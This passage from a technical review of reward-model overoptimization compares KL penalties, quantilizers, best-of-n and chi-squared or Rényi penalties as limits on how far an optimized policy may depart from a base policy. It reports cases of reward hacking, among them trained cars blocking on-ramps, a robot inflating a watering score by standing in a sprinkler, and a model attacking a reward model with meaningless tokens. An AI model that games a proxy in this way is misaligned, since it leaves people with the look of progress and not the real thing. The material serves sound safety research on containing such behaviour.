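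Sampling tests can miss the extreme errors that matter. The highest of 16,000 draws from the t⁻³ distribution is typically around 25, while the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats relied on errors above 10,000. Any conclusion about such errors assumes that the observed pattern continues beyond the sampled range. A reward model with a finite input length has a highest possible score and so cannot be heavy-tailed, but the practical concern is whether its scores look heavy-tailed over a wide enough range. The tests also measure the proxy U, not its error X. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a light-tailed proxy to have a heavy-tailed error, but a proxy that overlooks disasters would be such a case.

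*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily a tail estimate can mislead. Zhou estimated the *tail index* of the scores a toxicity classifier gave to the outputs of four language models. The index is 1/3 for a t⁻³ tail, zero for an exponential or normal tail and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise its index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Estimates of 0.9 to 1.2 suggested very heavy tails, although the scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. After he converted the scores to log-odds, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. He calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices takes about 31,400 prompts per model when the analysis uses the top 5% of scores. He notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their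 estimates were stable across thresholds.

A tail index of zero doesn't prove that a tail is light. Log-normal distributions and distributions with a tail of exp(−√t) both have an index of zero, but they are heavy-tailed in the sense that Theorem 1 requires. With the exp(−√t) tail, moving a probability of 10/t onto scores above t = 1,000,000 adds only 0.01 nats of KL divergence. A log-odds transformation can make a heavy tail light, so a designer should test the score in the form that training will optimize.

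For a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the shape of the upper tail of scores seems to depend on which outputs it scores. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had a small Llama model complete partial solutions to competition mathematics problems 5,000 times each. The top 20% of scores closely matched the tail of a normal distribution, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999 in two detailed examples, and nine other cases looked similar. Zhang and colleagues trained another model to attack the same reward model with meaningless sequences of tokens. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became clearly heavier than that of a normal distribution, and a second reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell.

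The two findings are compatible because a tail test describes only the distribution that the outputs came from. Ordinary answers to mathematics problems contain few of the sequences the attack found. A distribution can also have a heavier tail than the normal distribution without being heavy-tailed, as the exponential distribution does. Theorem 1 also concerns the tail under the base policy, not under a policy already trained to exploit the score. The attack does show that light tails on ordinary text don't guarantee that a reward model will withstand optimization.

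Proxies based on effects in the world may have heavier-tailed errors than reward models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designer underestimates how strongly people's preferences shift toward what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest predicted satisfaction had an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best setting reached 56,539. The simulated errors appeared heavy-tailed, but the model is too simple to show how common such errors are in deployed systems.

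## Limiting how much more likely any outcome may become

Sampling tests can miss extreme proxy errors, and a KL limit may not contain them, so a designer may want a limit that works whatever the errors are. One option is to cap the density ratio of every outcome.

Jessica Taylor's "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" proposes an agent with such a cap, called a *quantilizer*. It ranks outcomes by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q of the base policy. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best 10%, and outcomes within that group keep their relative probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to outcomes that the base policy can produce.

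### A guarantee that covers every cost

A quantilizer's density ratio w is 1/q for outcomes in the top fraction and zero for the rest. (An outcome on the boundary gets whatever probability is left, so its ratio lies in between.) Let c be any function that gives each outcome a cost of zero or more. Then the quantilizer's expected cost is

Eπ[c] = E0[wc] ≤ E0[c]/q

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the average cost of a quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base policy when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The designer doesn't have to know what the cost function is. It could be money lost. It could also be 1 for a particular disaster and 0 for everything else, in which case the inequality limits the probability of that disaster.

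The proof of the guarantee requires only that the base policy's average cost is finite, so the guarantee can hold even when the cost of a single action has no upper limit. A comment on the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* incorrectly states that the guarantee disappears in that case.

No policy that exceeds the cap has this guarantee. If a policy makes some outcome more than 1/q times as likely, the inequality fails for the cost function that assigns 1 to that outcome and 0 to all others.

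Among all the policies that respect the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. To see this, let m be the lowest score in the top fraction. For any policy with w ≤ 1/q,

Eπ[U] − m = E0[w(U − m)] ≤ E0[max(U − m, 0)]/q

The quantilizer reaches equality, because its density ratio is as large as possible wherever U exceeds m and zero wherever U is below m.

The cost function can also be the proxy error X = U − V. If the proxy never underestimates true value and overestimates it by k on average under the base policy, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. Carey (2019) restates Taylor's proof that no policy with the same maximum density ratio has a better worst case, in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In the worst case, all the error falls on the outcome whose probability rose by the largest factor.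 A policy that sometimes produces outcomes the base policy never produces has no guarantee, because the error on those outcomes could be any size without affecting k.

The guarantee assumes that the proxy never underestimates true value. If it can underestimate by up to b, the guarantee falls by a further b(1 − q)/q. If it can be wrong by any amount in either direction, huge overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the average, and Carey proves that exact imitation of the base policy is then the only strategy with any guarantee. If overestimates are limited but underestimates are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximization. Defining k as the average of max(X, 0), which counts only overestimates, avoids these problems. The guarantee then holds for any proxy, but k is larger.

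### Comparison with a KL limit

A quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/q), and any policy with density ratios of at most 1/q has at most that divergence. However, a policy with the same divergence can make some outcomes far more than 1/q times as likely. If the base policy causes some disaster with probability 10⁻⁹, the least divergent way to make it more likely is to scale down the probabilities of all other outcomes equally, as in the construction for heavy-tailed errors. Raising the disaster's probability to 0.059 then takes 0.059 log(5.9 × 10⁷) + 0.941 log 0.941 ≈ 1 nat. A KL limit of 1 nat therefore allows a policy that causes the disaster 59 million times as often as the base policy. A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹ also has a divergence of 1 nat, but it causes the disaster with probability at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

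| Base probability of the disaster | Highest probability within 1 nat | Highest probability for a quantilizer with q = e⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |

Under a KL limit, making a disaster a million times rarer under the base policy only about halves the probability that the limit allows. To keep a one-in-a-billion disaster from rising above 2.7 in a billion, the KL budget would have to be a billionth of a nat. By the σ√(2K) bound, that would limit any improvement in true value to 0.00005σ.

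An optimizer would cause the disaster only if the proxy rewarded it enough. If ordinary proxy scores are normally distributed, the best use of 1 nat on ordinary outcomes raises the average score by 1.41 standard deviations. Causing the disaster 5.9% of the time raises the average score more if the disaster scores over 24 standard deviations above average. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the size of the disaster's score doesn't matter. Its expected error is at most 1/q times the base policy's average overestimate, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart whenever that average is finite.

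The cap reduces how much the proxy score can rise for a given KL divergence. With normal scores, a quantilizer at 1 nat gains 1.02 standard deviations of proxy score, while exponential tilting gains 1.41. At 6.9 nats, where q = 0.001, the gap is smaller, with gains of 3.37 and 3.72.

A lower proxy score can come with a higher true value. In the earlier three-output example, the proxy ranks the worst output, C, first. C has a base probability of 2%, so a quantilizer outputs it with probability 0.02/q.

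| q | KL (nats) | Expected true value | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.880 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.850 | 10% |
| 0.064 | 2.75 | 0.743 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.400 | 100% |

With the quantilizer, true value peaks at 0.880, compared with 0.862 under tilting, and the break-even point is 2.75 nats instead of 1.10. The quantilizer does better because it can drop the mediocre output B completely without making C more likely relative to the good output A. It still overoptimizes when q is too small. The cap keeps a one-in-a-billion disaster rare, but an error that affects 2% of outcomes can account for every output once q falls to 0.02.

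### Best-of-n has a similar cap

Best-of-n can return an outcome only if at least one of its n draws produced it. If the outcome's base probability is p, the chance of this is at most np, so best-of-n makes no outcome more than n times as likely. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of returning the outcome as Fⁿ − (F − p)ⁿ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than it. For a rare outcome at the very top of the ranking, this is close to np.

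The argument doesn't depend on how the designer chooses among the n draws, so it also covers soft best-of-n. Choosing at random among the top m draws gives a tighter cap. On average, the n draws contain np copies of an outcome with base probability p, and each copy is chosen with probability at most 1/m, so the outcome's probability is at most np/m. Drawing 1,000 samples and picking one of the top 10 at random is a practical version of a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and its cap of 100 is exact.

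Ordinary best-of-n is also close to the best possible policy under its cap. When scores are normally distributed, best-of-100 raises the average score by 2.51 standard deviations, and a quantilizer with the same cap raises it by 2.67.

Comparing policies by KL divergence alone can make the more dangerous one look safer. If the base model causes a disaster once in a billion responses, best-of-1,000 sampling causes it at most once in a million, even though its KL divergence from the base model is about 5.9 nats. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could stay within 1 nat and cause the same disaster once in 17 responses.

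Best-of-n can still overoptimize. In the three-output example, best-of-19 outputs C 32% of the time, within its cap of 38%, but true value is already below the base policy's level. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tested, the cap no longer restricts any kind of error that occurs more than once in 60,000 responses from the base policy.

### Choosing q

Demski and Garrabrant suggest choosing q based on the cost the designer will accept. If that cost is r and the base policy's expected cost is k, then q = k/r. For instance, if the base policy's mistakes cost one cent per task on average and the designer will accept 50 cents, q can be as low as 0.02.

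The designer also needs to know whether the gain is worth the risk. When the cost is the proxy's overestimate, the guaranteed true value is Eπ[U] − k/q, and the best q makes this as large as possible. Start with a very small top fraction and enlarge it. Admitting more outcomes improves the guarantee as long as they score above the current guarantee, so the designer should stop when the lowest score admitted, m, equals the guarantee. At that point

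E0[max(U − m, 0)] = k

and the guaranteed true value is m itself. The table applies this rule to normally distributed proxy scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Average overestimate k | Best q | Expected proxy score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 3.02 | 2.72 |

Underestimating k is much worse than overestimating it. A designer who assumes k = 0.01 and sets q = 0.026 expects a true value of at least 1.94, but if k is really 0.1, the guarantee is only −1.48. Assuming k = 0.1 when it is really 0.01 lowers the guarantee from 1.94 to 1.39.

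The post *when to use quantilization* compares quantilization with its two extremes, full maximization and imitation of the base policy. Full maximization almost never gives the best guarantee, because k/q grows without limit as q shrinks, and the proxy score grows more slowly if its average under the base policy is finite. Imitation is best when proxy scores vary too little for optimization to gain much. Quantilizing is most useful when some fairly common actions are much better than the average action.

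Estimating k is difficult when most of it comes from rare disasters. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses a standard test to bound the probability of breaking a safety rule. If N independent runs of the base policy contain no violations, the designer can be confident at level 1 − (1 − ε)^N that the probability of a violation is at most ε. After ten thousand clean runs, the designer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.03%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then violate the rule up to 3% of the time. Confirming a rate of at most one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs.

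Cloete and colleagues also enforce a cap during reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Projected PPO, which adjusts the agent's action probabilities at each step so that no action is more than α times as likely as under a safe base policy. For a single decision, α corresponds to 1/q, but over several decisions the factors multiply.

### The need for a safe and capable base policy

A quantilizer multiplies the base policy's risk. If 1% of the base policy's actions are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only disastrous actions. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted base policy would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human writing and prompted to write as a good person describing a plan. The model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the answers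 more useful but the imitated person's mistakes more dangerous. The model's rarest outputs might even imitate a deceptive AI.

One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other ways of optimizing, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter considers them suitable when the training data are safe and the task needs little selection, and sees unsafe training data as a more serious weakness than the factor of 1/q.

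An ordinary base policy can also have a high expected cost. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. These may roughly cancel under the base policy, but a quantilizer could select the bad ones and lose the good ones. Carey found that only imitation has a guarantee when errors are large in both directions, as they are here.

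The guarantee also assumes that the base policy stays the same when people learn how the selection works. A discussion under *when to use quantilization* gives the example of hiring teachers at random from those whose measured performance exceeds a threshold. This works if only a limited number of teachers have inflated scores. If teachers learn of the rule and start teaching to the test, k rises and the old q is no longer safe.

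A quantilizer is of little use for finding solutions that its base policy would almost never produce, even if that policy is safe, because the cap applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If only one plan in a million solves the problem, making success likely requires q near one in a million. Disasters could then become nearly a million times more likely too.

Other alignment methods face the same difficulty as quantilizers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound for every alignment method that relies on a reward model with a given error under the base policy. How close a method is guaranteed to get to a better policy depends on the base policy's *coverage* of that policy. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines coverage as the better policy's average density ratio. The remedy is a better base policy, which lets q stay large.

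Finding rare solutions also takes a lot of computation. Quantilizing by sampling takes about 1/q draws, so a thousand draws give only 6.9 nats of optimization. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation. A commenter suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeated sampling. Another suggests feeding selected outputs back into training so that the model's typical output gradually improves. Each round of this multiplies the cap, so three rounds at q = 0.1 could make an outcome up to a thousand times more likely than under the original model.

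Demski and Garrabrant object that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The designer can respond by fixing q in advance from an estimate of k, instead of lowering it for as long as the proxy score improves. The probability of disaster also rises by the full factor of 1/q only in the worst case. If disasters are no more common among high-scoring outcomes than among others, their probability does not rise above the base level for any q.

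### Experiments with quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in a few states. The agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose that 1% of states are corrupt and true rewards elsewhere are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper's formula sets δ to 0.9. About a tenth of all states are uncorrupted and meet this threshold, so fewer than one in ten of the qualifying states is corrupt, and the expected true reward is at least 0.8. An agent that maximized observed reward might choose a corrupt state with no true reward. The method requires that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and that the agent can visit every state safely.

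Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of human play as the base policy. In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true value was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the top-scoring recordings, with q as low as 0.01.

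Agents trained to maximize the proxy scored highly on it in all three games but had low true value. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper did substantially better than simple imitation of all the recordings. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperformed the baselines, which is true of the maximizers but not of imitation.

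Video Pinball was the only game in which the proxy could never underestimate true value, so it was the only one for which the theory gave a guarantee. Its weak result may be due to a shortage of data. The top 1% of its 380 recordings contained about four, compared with 38 in Hopper. A network trained on so few examples may also do things that none of the players did, which the density-ratio cap does not cover.

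## Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared or Rényi penalty

A designer who selects among samples can cap every density ratio exactly, but nobody can check the ratio for every possible output of a trained network. A penalty on an average is easier to apply during training. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can stay small even when a few ratios are enormous. Averaging the ratio itself penalizes those few much more heavily.

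### The chi-squared bound

The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the density ratio w under the base policy:

χ² = E0[(w − 1)²] = Eπ[w] − 1

(Some authors divide this by two.) The gain in true value equals Cov0(V, w), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations. Therefore

|Eπ[V] − E0[V]| ≤ σ√χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of V under the base policy. This requires only that V has a finite variance, whereas the KL bound σ√(2K) requires tails no fatter than those of a normal distribution. The weaker assumption makes the bound loose under strong optimization. Best-of-n has χ² = (n−1)²/(2n−1), or 499 at n = 1,000, so the chi-squared bound lets true value move by 22 standard deviations. For a normally distributed V, the KL bound allows only 3.4.

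Unlike KL divergence, χ² detects the policies that defeat a KL limit. With an error tail of t⁻³, moving 0.1% of the probability onto errors above 10,000 adds only 0.02 nats of KL divergence, but gives a χ² of about a million. As the threshold t rises, the KL divergence of such policies goes to zero while their χ² grows in proportion to t. However, χ² fails to detect them when the error has infinite variance. With a tail of t^(−1.5), the same construction raises the expected error by as much as before, but its KL divergence and χ² both go to zero.

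### Linear instead of exponential reweighting

Suppose a designer maximizes λEπ[U] − χ²/2. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = max(0, λ(U − t))

where the threshold t makes w average to 1. The density ratio now rises linearly with the proxy score, whereas tilting makes it rise exponentially. For small λ, every output keeps some probability and w = 1 + λ(U − E0[U]). The gain in true value, Cov0(V, w), is then exactly λCov0(U, V). So if U and V are positively correlated under the base policy, true value rises in a straight line with λ, whatever the proxy's errors look like. It can start to fall only after the lowest-scoring output has lost all its probability.

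That can happen early if some outputs have very low scores. If the lowest score is 5 standard deviations below the mean, the straight line ends at χ² = 0.04. In the three-output example, where the proxy ranks the worst output C slightly above the best output A, the line continues until λ ≈ 14, when the mediocre output B reaches probability zero.

| λ | True value, KL penalty | True value, chi-squared penalty |
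|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 0.789 | 0.791 |
| 14 | 0.842 | 0.878 |
| 29 | 0.862 | 0.875 |
| 121 | 0.743 | 0.857 |
| 250 | 0.471 | 0.832 |
| 715 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

The peak is only slightly higher with the chi-squared penalty than with the KL penalty, but a designer has much more room for error in choosing λ. Break-even comes at about 50 times the best λ, compared with about 4 times under the KL penalty.

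### A guarantee based on the correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that holds for any policy that produces only outputs the base policy can produce. Let ρ be the correlation between U and V under the base policy, and let g and v be the gains in proxy score and true value, each in base-policy standard deviations. The standardized proxy is ρ times the standardized true value plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average remainder rises by at most √((1−ρ²)χ²), which leaves

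v ≥ (g − √((1−ρ²)χ²))/ρ

The right side is positive when g exceeds √((1−ρ²)χ²). Since g cannot exceed √χ², the policy has to achieve more than a fraction √(1−ρ²) of the largest proxy gain its χ² allows. That fraction is 44% when ρ = 0.9, 87% when ρ = 0.5 and 95% when ρ = 0.3. A guaranteed improvement is therefore possible at any positive correlation, but with a weak proxy the policy's proxy gain has to be close to the maximum.

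Splitting true value instead of the proxy gives a sharper result. The part of V that is uncorrelated with U can respond only to the part of w that is not linear in U, which has variance χ² − g². Therefore

v ≥ ρg − √((1−ρ²)(χ² − g²))

This bound is positive under the same condition and exact when w is linear in U. At the chi-squared peak in the three-output example, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a gain of 0.58 standard deviations. The sharper bound guarantees 0.86, which is the actual gain.

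Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training objective, the proxy score minus σU√(1−ρ²) times √χ². The base policy has no gain and no penalty, so the bound on true gain is zero there and at least zero for the policy that maximizes the objective. That policy's true value therefore cannot be lower than the base policy's. Overestimating ρ makes the penalty too weak. If ρ is 0.9 but is estimated as 0.99, the coefficient on √χ² is 0.14σU when it should be 0.44σU.

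They also show that for every ρ below 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both U and V but no policy makes the bound positive. In their examples, much of the proxy's variation is between situations that the agent cannot choose. The same could happen with a language model, which doesn't choose its prompts. A reward model that gives higher scores to responses to easy prompts may have a high correlation with true value across the whole dataset, even if it ranks responses to the same prompt badly, so the designer should also check the correlation within each prompt.

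### Results in five environments

In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used five environments with a known true reward, or a gold reward model in the case of the chatbot. The proxies were:

- average vehicle speed in a traffic simulator, where the true aim was short commutes
- a pandemic objective that left out the political cost of restrictions
- a diabetes treatment objective that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin
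- a small reward model for a chatbot
- a tomato-watering score that a robot could inflate by standing in a sprinkler

All five proxies correlated positively with true reward under the base policy, but training on them without a penalty lowered true reward below the base policy's. In the traffic simulator, for example, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster.

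The team computed KL and chi-squared penalties by comparing either the actions that the two policies take in each state or their occupancy measures, which also reflect how often each policy reaches each state. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds at the best penalty strength, with occupancy measured over state-action pairs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy | Trained on true reward |
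|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

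The chi-squared occupancy penalty did best in all four multi-step environments, but its lead over the KL version was large only in the tomato world. With occupancy measured over states alone, KL did better in the pandemic simulator (−10.24 against −10.68). For the chatbot, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs across seeds (0.27).

For glucose, the choice of divergence mattered much less than whether the penalty compared the policies' action probabilities or the states they reached. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step takes nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based only on action probabilities, which includes KL and χ², can guarantee an improvement. A chatbot that gives a single response doesn't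 have this problem, because the two comparisons are the same in that case.

These results show what a penalty can achieve when its strength is chosen using the true reward. A designer would have to estimate that reward from a small set of true scores. Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the team trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the density ratio from its output. The team did not train the chatbot on the gold model because enough optimization could exploit that model too.

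### Coverage

Coverage, the average density ratio of a policy π, is C = Eπ[w] = 1 + χ². It determines how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the base policy's outputs to those of π. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

Eπ[|X|] = E0[w|X|] ≤ ε√C

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the base policy. If ε = 0.05, the average error is at most 0.1 for a policy with a coverage of 4 and at most 0.5 for one with a coverage of 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a coverage of 100, and best-of-n has a coverage of about n/2.

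*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this inequality to redesign direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the policy's implicit proxy is (log w)/λ. Its method, *chi-squared preference optimization*, changes this to (w + log w)/λ, which corresponds to a penalty equal to the sum of KL and half of χ². The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which is necessary for the policy to determine its implicit proxy. If proxy scores run from 0 to R, the largest possible density ratio is roughly 1 + λR, compared with exp(λR) under KL alone. For λR = 10, these are about 11 and 22,000.

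Huang and colleagues prove that with M comparisons between outputs of the base policy, the trained policy falls short of any other policy π* by at most an amount proportional to √(C*/M), where C* is the coverage of π*. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose typical outputs appear often enough in the data. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest coverage value of any policy the model could learn, which can be enormous.

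The guarantee requires that the model can represent the ideal policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two scores. The constant in front of √(C*/M) grows exponentially with the range of true values, and the best λ depends on C*, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues prove that a guarantee depending only on C* is impossible for preferences that no single score can describe.

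An example with four possible responses illustrates how the KL penalty fails when a reward model is trained on M comparisons. Half the time, the base policy gives a safe response with a true value of ½. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2M), and one has a true value of 1 and the other 0. Otherwise, it gives a common response with a true value of 0. There is about a 14% chance that none of the comparisons includes a rare response. The data then cannot distinguish the two rare responses, and the reward model may give the bad one the top score.

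Suppose this has happened with M = 1,000. At λ = 20, tilting gives the bad rare response most of the probability, and expected true value is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the base policy. Under a pure chi-squared penalty of the same strength, expected true value is 0.497. A KL penalty with λ = 7 gives 0.47, so in this example KL fails only if the designer chooses the wrong strength. Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate case in which the KL penalty fails at every strength.

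### When best-of-n is good enough

Every method that relies on an imperfect reward model can fall short of a better policy, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* puts the worst-case shortfall at ¼ε√C* or more, where C* is the coverage of the better policy. Best-of-n has a guarantee with two terms, apart from constant factors:

shortfall ≤ R·C*·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term is the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as the better policy's outputs. The second is the risk of choosing an output that the reward model overrates, and it follows from the coverage inequality because best-of-n has coverage of at most n. Choosing n to balance the terms gives a shortfall that shrinks like ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shortfall is proportional to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to a tenth therefore improves the guarantee by a factor of 10 for the best method but only 4.6 for best-of-n.

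Best-of-n is close to optimal when the largest density ratio of the better policy is not much above its average. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition. If the base policy is right with probability p, a policy that gives only the base policy's right answers makes each of them exactly 1/p times as likely. About (1/p)log(R/ε) samples are then enough, which is 92 when p = 0.05 and R/ε = 100.

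Best-of-n can do badly when n is too large. Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 outputs correctly, but overrates the rest by 1 and ranks them above all the others. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.03, but best-of-1,000 selects an overrated output 63% of the time.

### Pessimistic selection

The same paper proposes *inference-time pessimism*, which samples approximately from the chi-squared optimum w = max(0, λ(U − t)). It works in three steps:

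1. Draw N responses and find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, λ(U − t)) over the sample is 1.
2. Go through a new batch of N responses, accepting each with probability w divided by the largest possible w.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one more draw from the base policy if none is accepted.

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to produce each of five responses, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. With λ = 5, the threshold is 0.425 and the density ratios are 2.375, 1.375, 0.875, 0.375 and 0, so the top response has a 47.5% chance of selection. With λ = 20, the threshold rises to 0.675, and the top two responses have chances of 90% and 10%.

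Pessimistic selection separates the number of samples N from the strength of optimization λ, whereas in best-of-n, drawing more samples also means optimizing harder. With pessimistic selection, the shortfall is at most about ε√C* + C*/λ + λε² for every sufficiently large N. Choosing λ = √C*/ε makes all three terms equal to ε√C*, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant. Pessimistic selection needs roughly λR samples, up to a logarithmic factor, while sampling from the exponential tilt by the same accept-or-reject method can take about exp(λR).

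The experiments used 20,000 responses per prompt on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry exams (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, at N = 8,192. Each cell lists the pessimistic method first and best-of-n second.

| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
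|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimistic selection scored higher than best-of-n in eight of the twelve cases and at most about one point lower in the others, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. All three tasks have right and wrong answers, and in theory best-of-n with a well-chosen n should work almost as well on such tasks. The comparison also favored pessimistic selection, which used the best λ for each case, while best-of-n used a fixed n that was probably too large for the weakest reward models.

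### Rényi penalties

KL, chi-squared and density-ratio limits all belong to one family. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

Dα = log(E0[w^α])/(α − 1)

The Rényi divergence Dα approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Dα never decreases as α rises, so an upper bound at one order also holds at every lower order.

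Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest proxy score for a given limit on Dα. Its density ratio is proportional to

max(0, U − t)^(1/(α−1))

At α = 2 this is the linear rule above. For very large α the exponent is close to zero, so all outputs above the threshold get nearly the same density ratio, as in a quantilizer. The table compares orders at a limit of 1 nat. For each order, it gives the largest possible rise in a normally distributed proxy score, in standard deviations, and the highest probability a policy can give to a disaster with a base probability of 10⁻⁹.

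| Order α | Largest proxy gain | Highest probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 1.41 | 5.9% |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 1.16 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.08 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No upper limit (density-ratio cap) | 1.02 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

Moving from KL to χ² gives up 18% of the possible proxy gain and makes the worst case about 1,400 times less likely. Higher orders reduce the risk much further and give up little more of the gain. As with a quantilizer, no order helps against a common error. If the highest-scoring outputs have total base probability m, a limit of log(1/m) nats at any order lets the policy produce nothing else.

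Zhang and colleagues also bound how far the proxy score can rise. They assume that scores are *sub-Weibull*, meaning that the probability of a deviation larger than t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. This includes heavy tails, for which θ is below 1. The rise is then at most

B(2^(1/θ)(Dα + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where B measures the spread of the scores and c depends on α and θ. The bound is finite for any Rényi limit, which rules out an unlimited proxy score at a small divergence. However, its constants are very large. For θ = ½ and α = 2, c is about 9.1, so even at zero divergence, where the score cannot rise at all, the bound allows a rise of 335B. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is smaller up to about 12 nats. Beyond that, it grows exponentially with D2 and the new bound becomes the better one.

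Power-law tails are not sub-Weibull, but Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a bound for many of them. A limit on Dα bounds the average of any quantity whose moment of order α/(α−1) is finite under the base policy. Any α above 1.5 is enough for an error with a tail of t⁻³, while a tail of t^(−1.5) requires α above 3.

None of these limits on the proxy guarantees a gain in true value, because a modest rise in the proxy can still come entirely from error. The inequalities also apply to the true value V and limit how far it can fall, but guaranteeing an improvement requires information about how V is related to the proxy U, such as their correlation.

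### Experiments with heavy-tailed rewards

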